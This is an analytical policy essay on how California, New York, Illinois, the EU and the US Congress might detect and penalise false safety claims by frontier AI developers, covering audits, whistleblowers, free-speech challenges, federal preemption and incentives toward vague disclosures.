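A large developer must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. It must send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and share such reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except those whom the report accuses. An internal report could lead the company to correct a false claim before publishing it. It could also help the state later, because a company whose directors had received a warning would struggle to argue that it made the claim in good faith.

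### New York's new office

The new office under the RAISE Act is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and regularly examines their books. When Governor Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025, she announced that the office would assess large developers and publish yearly reports.

The amended Act does not appear to give the office the power to examine AI developers as the department examines banks. The office's best option may be to make a rule requiring developers to submit test logs along with their summaries, so that its staff could compare the two.

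Employees could also tell the regulator that a statement is false. New York's general whistleblower law protects employees, former employees and some independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers. The auditor must determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, which includes following the developer's own framework. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. A developer that fails to have the audit done risks the Act's main civil penalty (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

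The Act tries to keep the auditor independent. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the results. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant does not depend on the plant's owner for future work.

The developer can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies. These limits protect secrets, but they make it harder to compare hundreds of pages of test results or to show someone else a suspicious entry.

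Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so readers may be able to tell whether the auditor examined original logs or only interviewed managers, unless the developer redacts that part.

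### The EU's power to test a model

The EU's AI Act requires providers to keep technical documents on how they tested a model and what they found. The Commission can demand these documents under Article 91.

Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider has complied, or to investigate serious risks from one of the most powerful models. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that gives the Commission a false answer.

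The EU's whistleblower directive also covers violations of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former workers as well as employees, so it would protect an outside tester whom SB 53 does not cover.

### Who could discover a test that never happened?

Suppose a developer's framework requires a biology test before each release. An engineer runs out of time and logs a passing score without running the test. The company then states in its system card that it completed the test. The nuclear equivalent is a technician recording a backup generator test that never took place.

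| System | Who could discover it | Evidence that could expose it | How it could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Resident or visiting inspectors, investigators, co-workers | Door records, fuel use, data from the generator's controls | Inspectors may not check that test |
| California | Co-workers, or the Attorney General after a tip | Testimony, computer records | Nobody reports it, or the records no longer exist |
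| New York | Co-workers, the Attorney General, perhaps the new office | The same, plus any test data the office requires | The office may receive only summaries |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The auditor, as well as co-workers and the Attorney General | The model's saved answers, computer records | The auditor may trust the log |
| EU | The AI Office, its experts, whistleblowers | Technical documents, a new test of the model | The office may not ask about that test |

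An AI test can leave as many traces as a generator test. The company's systems may have saved the model's answer to each question and recorded when the test ran and how much computing it used. If the company logged a passing score for a test it never ran, an auditor would quickly discover this by asking for the answers, but not by reading only the log.

Repeating the test is a less reliable way to discover this lie, though it can help show whether the model is dangerous. If the model fails badly, the Commission has good reason to doubt the original score. But if the model passes, the new result gives no sign that the first test never happened.

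Detection also depends on how many people were involved. If one engineer invented the score, perhaps nobody else knows, and the company may be repeating it in good faith. If managers ordered the engineer to invent it, more people could report the lie, but the managers may also control the records that would prove it.

### Should California have required checks from the start?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in late 2025 that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". It predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, and would probably reach only fairly egregious cases. The group opposed using SB 53 as the model for a federal law, but its criticism also applies to California.

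The outside audits that lawmakers dropped from SB 53 would have been a stronger check. Auditors would have examined whether developers followed their own safety protocols, and the Attorney General would have received the results. The Assembly committee that added the audits in July 2025 approved the bill 9 to 0, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

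The main defence of SB 53 is that California needs evidence before it can write good detailed rules. Ziosi and colleagues argue that acting too early could lock in rules that do not work, while waiting could leave the public exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence while a "robust verification ecosystem" develops. One member of the writing group has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, a regulator under the Act, and another has joined Anthropic, a company the Act covers.

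Business groups also doubted that there were enough competent auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, a duty of confidentiality and clear standards, and to face consequences for misconduct.

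Experts still disagree about how to test for some dangers, which is a good reason for caution about audits that judge whether a model is safe. It is a weaker reason not to check whether a company ran a test at all, because an auditor can look for the model's saved answers without settling how much a biology test reveals about the risk of an attack. The auditor would still need some technical skill and would have to protect the company's secrets. But California could have required developers to keep their test logs without involving auditors.

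Some developers now support outside checks. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois Act. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. Anthropic also proposed that outside evaluators read a company's unredacted risk report and say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate. This could expose a developer that used a trade secrecy claim to hide a skipped test.

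A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to have licensed organisations verify their compliance twice a year. These organisations would have access to the developers' staff, records and unredacted documents. A federal centre would review the results and could refer cases to the Attorney General.

### California's voluntary system for auditors

California has started to build an AI auditing profession, but it does not yet require frontier developers to use auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", which assess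 AI systems and models.

The SB 813 framework is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The framework takes effect on 1 January 2027. The registry does not have to be fully running until January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. By then, Illinois developers will have been subject to mandatory audits for a year.

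A voluntary audit system may reveal little about the companies that most need checking, because a developer with something to hide can decline. It could still be useful if customers or insurers started to insist on audits. It could also answer some of the business groups' objections by giving auditors common standards before the state makes audits compulsory.

### The proposal to put evaluators inside AI companies

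On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1), which would make outside checks compulsory by having the state assign "embedded evaluators" to large developers. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models.

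Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary of the bill, that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control came from companies that chose to disclose it. She writes that it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's reporting threshold.

The bill would change several of the provisions that limit what California can learn:

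- Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours instead of 15 days, and within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- The definition of an incident would cover the kinds of loss of control that occurred in the summer of 2026.
- Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them.
- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information about an incident.
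- Whistleblowers would have stronger protection.

The strictest requirements would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, this threshold would cover a company with powerful models and few customers.

Embedded evaluators would be the closest equivalent in AI law to the NRC's resident inspectors. An evaluator who worked at the company could ask to watch the biology test, or notice that nobody had scheduled it. The state would assign the evaluators, so a developer could not choose the most lenient firm, which it might do in Illinois.

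How much evaluators discovered would depend on their access. An evaluator who could open the testing systems at any time might catch an invented score within days, but one who had to request each document might see only what the company had prepared. Evaluators would also need to understand the tests well enough to know what was missing, and the shortage of qualified people that worries the business groups would affect them too.

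## Could these prohibitions be struck down, or lead developers to say less?

Courts are unlikely to strike down California's whole ban on false safety statements, but they could stop the state from applying it to some political statements. SB 53's publication duties are easier to challenge, and Congress could override the entire Act. Even if the law survives, it gives developers some reason to publish less and promise less. No company appears to have challenged SB 53 in court.

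### Lies in advertising and lies in public debate

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, including speech by companies. *Commercial speech*, such as advertising, gets less protection than political argument, and the Supreme Court has allowed governments to ban it when it is misleading. If a developer's sales team assures a hospital that a model cannot explain how to make nerve agents, while knowing that it can, the developer has no serious free speech defence.

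But SB 53's ban applies in any setting. Suppose a developer's chief executive writes a newspaper article opposing a new AI bill and claims the company's safeguards make a catastrophe practically impossible. The executive is taking part in a political debate about a question on which experts disagree.

The leading case on lies outside commerce is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely said at a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made this lie a federal crime, but the Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. Four of the six justices applied a very demanding test and noted that the government could expose such lies by publishing a list of medal winners. The other two, Breyer and Kagan, used a more lenient test and suggested that a narrower law might survive, such as one covering only lies that were material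 or caused specific harm.

SB 53 is narrower than the Stolen Valor Act because it requires a false statement to be material, covers only a developer's claims about its own models and practices, and imposes no criminal penalty. But outsiders have more trouble exposing a false claim about an unpublished test than a false claim to a medal, because they can look up medal winners but have no access to the test.

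The ban is harder to defend in one respect, because a company can violate it through carelessness. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court protected honest errors in criticism of public officials, because people who fear liability for mistakes will also hold back true statements. The Court has accepted a negligence standard elsewhere, including in some defamation cases, so it is unclear whether carelessness is enough here. The ban would be hardest to defend if it were used to penalize an honest but careless claim in a political article. New York's original version, which covered only knowing falsehoods, would have been less vulnerable to this challenge.

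### Is a system card commercial speech?

Many important safety claims appear in system cards and launch announcements, which both inform public debate and help sell a product. A California case against Nike suggests how the state's courts might treat such claims. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued the company under the Unfair Competition Law over its public replies to reports of bad conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that it was contributing to a debate about globalisation.

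The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against Nike in 2002. It held that Nike's replies were commercial speech because a business was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2003 without settling the question.

On that reasoning, a system card is commercial speech because it describes a product and business customers read it. Federal courts might disagree. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts differ on how far commercial speech extends beyond advertising and similar offers to sell something.

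To overturn the whole ban, a company would also have to show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*. That would be difficult because so many of the covered statements are in sales material, system cards and reports to officials. More likely, a company penalised for a political statement would win its own case and the rest of the ban would survive.

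### Can California make developers publish?

SB 53 also requires developers to publish frameworks and risk summaries. Laws that force companies to speak raise a separate free speech problem, and Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three tests that courts apply to such laws.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The default for laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
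| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Required commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

Most disclosure laws survive the *Zauderer* test, and few survive strict scrutiny. The choice of test therefore often decides the case.

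A California law required large social media platforms to report to the state's Attorney General on how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other categories that the state had chosen. It also penalised material omissions and misrepresentations in those reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting rules because they made companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The court suggested that California could still require companies to disclose the policies they already had. The state settled the case in 2025 and gave up enforcing the rules.

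Another Ninth Circuit case is closer to SB 53. The court blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children and on their plans to reduce them. It objected that businesses would have to "opine on" the danger of harmful content. SB 53 similarly makes large developers assess a danger that the state has defined. But the children's law required companies to judge other people's speech, which raises a censorship concern that a test for biological weapons does not.

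### xAI's lawsuit

The first major test of AI disclosure rules concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025. It argued that the law violated its right to free speech and would expose trade secrets, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that xAI also called the law too vague.

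In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and decided it was too early to tell whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. He warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

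xAI appealed. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's reply that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, took California's side and argued that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about products. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse Bernal's ruling, and the court had published no decision by 28 November.

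A ruling for xAI would not directly affect SB 53's ban on false statements, because AB 2013 concerns what companies must disclose. But it could make SB 53's publication duties much harder to defend.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts, not judgments. SB 53 requires both. It requires facts such as a model's release date and the extent to which outside assessors took part in testing, but also a summary of catastrophic risk assessments, which includes judgments about how likely and how serious a danger is. A recent climate case suggests the distinction could matter. The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

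California has a decent defense of SB 53. The Act lets each developer choose its own tests and danger thresholds, so no developer has to endorse the state's opinion of how dangerous AI is. Several large developers had also published frameworks before the law required them, and the *X Corp.* court was more comfortable with requiring companies to disclose existing policies.

If a court struck down only the publication duties, developers could lawfully say nothing, but the ban would still cover anything they chose to say.

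### Information for a licensing agency

The NRC's accuracy rule raises few of these problems. A utility that applies for a reactor licence is asking the government for permission to do something dangerous, and the NRC needs facts about the plant to decide. The rule requires the company to give the NRC those facts and doesn't make it address the public, although the NRC publishes many of the documents it receives.

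The rule also does not restrict public debate, because it does not cover what a utility tells a newspaper. In *Alvarez*, even the four justices who applied the most demanding test accepted that the government can punish lies told to officials about official matters.

The Constitution limits the conditions that governments can attach to permits, including licences. An NRC rule that made utilities praise nuclear power would be unconstitutional, but asking them about a backup generator's test results is well within the limits.

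California's confidential reports share some of these advantages. A developer that lies to the Office of Emergency Services about its internal models would struggle to present the lie as a contribution to public debate, because it is deceiving officials. The First Amendment does not apply to European regulators.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

*Preemption* means that federal law overrides state law. It normally requires an act of Congress, or a rule that Congress has authorised an agency to make. A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, so the administration has had to use less direct methods.

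Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws, and threatened the broadband funding of states with such laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. A ban on false safety claims is close to an anti-fraud law. SB 53's publication duties are more open to challenge, because the order directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment.

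Progress since then has been slow:

- **Lawsuits.** The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026. It supported xAI's suit against a Colorado law on AI decisions about jobs, loans and healthcare, but Stateline reports that Colorado has since repealed the disputed provision. The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53.
- **The list of burdensome laws.** It was due on 11 March, along with the funding rules. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the Commerce Department had missed both deadlines, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found the list still unpublished in June.
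- **Consumer protection law.** The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, explains that it concerns companies that secretly distort their models' outputs. SB 53 does not require developers to change any outputs, so the statement has little bearing on it. The digital rights group EFF (2026) and its allies also argue that the commission cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place.

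The task force could argue that SB 53 unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to a California law on pork from farms in other states. SB 53 treats developers from California and elsewhere alike, so it would probably survive too.

### Bills in Congress

Congress is the greater threat to these prohibitions. A 2025 budget bill would have barred enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would preempt some state AI laws but leave states their powers over matters such as child protection and zoning, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

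In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that this draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

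The House wording would probably suspend SB 53's rules on frameworks. Its effect on the false-statement ban is less clear. A developer would argue that the ban applies only to companies that develop frontier models, and California would reply that the ban regulates what those companies say, not how they build models. The Unfair Competition Law applies to every business, so California's current suit against OpenAI would have a better chance of surviving.

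Preemption would not necessarily protect developers that lie. If a federal law required developers to report catastrophic risks to a federal agency, a developer that lied in a report could face prosecution under the general false-statements statute. Losing the state penalties would matter more for careless claims and for claims made only to the public.

Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president who still opposed regulation. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written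 for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Democrats would need many Republican votes to override one, so SB 53 will probably still be in force well into 2027.

### Does the ban reward silence?

A developer that publishes more safety claims has more chances to get one wrong. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of containing a careless and material error, and the errors are independent. A system card with 50 claims then has about a 39% chance of containing at least one such error (1 − 0.99^50), compared with about 5% for a card with five claims. A cautious lawyer would recommend the shorter card, although the longer one is more useful to the public.

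The fines alone should not worry a large developer much. Even at $1 million per error, the expected penalty is $500,000 for the long card and $50,000 for the short one. That difference is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue. Bad publicity, subpoenas and private lawsuits could cost far more.

American securities law has the same problem. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission. They can still sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A company may therefore run less risk under that rule by avoiding a subject than by discussing part of it.

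Some evidence suggests that liability affects how much companies say. In 1995 Congress gave companies more protection from lawsuits over their forecasts. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that high-technology firms issued more forecasts after the change. Financial forecasts differ from safety claims, and other changes in those years may have contributed, but the result fits the objection.

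However, in 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, in theory, a ban on lying can lead companies to disclose everything, even if they have no duty to speak. If ten developers each know their own score on a safety test and cannot lie about it, the one with the best score publishes it. Customers then assume that the silent companies are worse, so the second-best developer publishes too, to avoid being taken for an average member of the silent group. This continues until only the worst developer is left, with nothing to gain by publishing.

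The theory holds only if customers know that each developer has a score and treat silence as bad news. In laboratory experiments, people are often not suspicious enough of missing information. Silence about safety tests is even harder to interpret, because each developer runs different tests and outsiders may not know that a test exists.

### How SB 53 limits silence

SB 53 sets a minimum for disclosure by requiring a framework and a transparency report, so it does not rely on customers to draw that conclusion. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, a developer must publish the report before it deploys the model.

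However, the Act does not specify how long or detailed a risk summary must be, so a developer could reduce a hundred pages of test results to a few careful paragraphs. The public also learns less about models that developers use only internally. According to the California State Assembly, a late amendment removed risk assessments for those models from the public disclosure requirements.

The good-faith exception is a better answer for estimates. Suppose a developer writes that its model has a 10% chance of giving an amateur serious help with a biological weapon, and explains how it reached that figure. If later research puts the chance at 40%, the exception should still protect the developer, as long as the estimate was honest and reasonable. A vague assurance that the risk is "low" might get less protection if the developer had ignored evidence against it.

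The exception cannot remove the fear of a lawsuit. After a disaster, when the warning signs look obvious, a court may have to judge whether an earlier estimate was reasonable. The exception also applies only to SB 53's ban. The advocacy groups that sued five developers in November did so under a different law, and they quoted the companies' own warnings against them.

### Vague promises

A framework gives developers a stronger reason to be vague. One company might promise that biologists will spend at least 40 hours trying to get dangerous help from each new model. Another might promise to "evaluate biological risks as appropriate". If the biologists at the first company stop after 35 hours, it has broken its framework. The second company could stop after five hours and argue that five was appropriate.

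Much of the incentive to say less comes from SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks, not from its ban on false statements. The requirement has no good-faith exception. A vague promise protects a company from accusations of breaking either rule, as the dispute over OpenAI's ambiguous wording suggests.

SB 53 makes it awkward to weaken a promise later. If the first company replaced "at least 40 hours" with "as appropriate", it would have to publish and justify the change, and competitors and journalists could compare the two versions. But a company whose framework was vague from the start would have no such change to explain. The Attorney General could argue that an extremely vague framework fails to comply with the Act because it does not describe the company's approach at all. That argument would work against an empty document, but probably not against a merely cautious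 one.

### How the nuclear rule treats a missing fact

Under the nuclear rule, a utility cannot reduce its legal risk by leaving out bad results. Even a one-line report that its backup generator "performed acceptably" is incomplete, and therefore a violation, if the reviewer needed to know about failed tests.

A nuclear company also has more reason to be specific. An applicant that describes its safety tests in general terms can expect questions from NRC staff, and it has to wait for its licence until they are satisfied. A developer in California can release its model without satisfying anyone that its framework is specific enough.

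The nuclear rule solves only part of the problem because it does not cover what a company tells the public. California could not easily extend a completeness duty to public statements, because developers would then have to tell the public everything material about catastrophic risk, including contested judgments. Courts might well apply strict scrutiny to such a requirement. A duty to give complete test records to a state agency in confidence would be much easier to defend.
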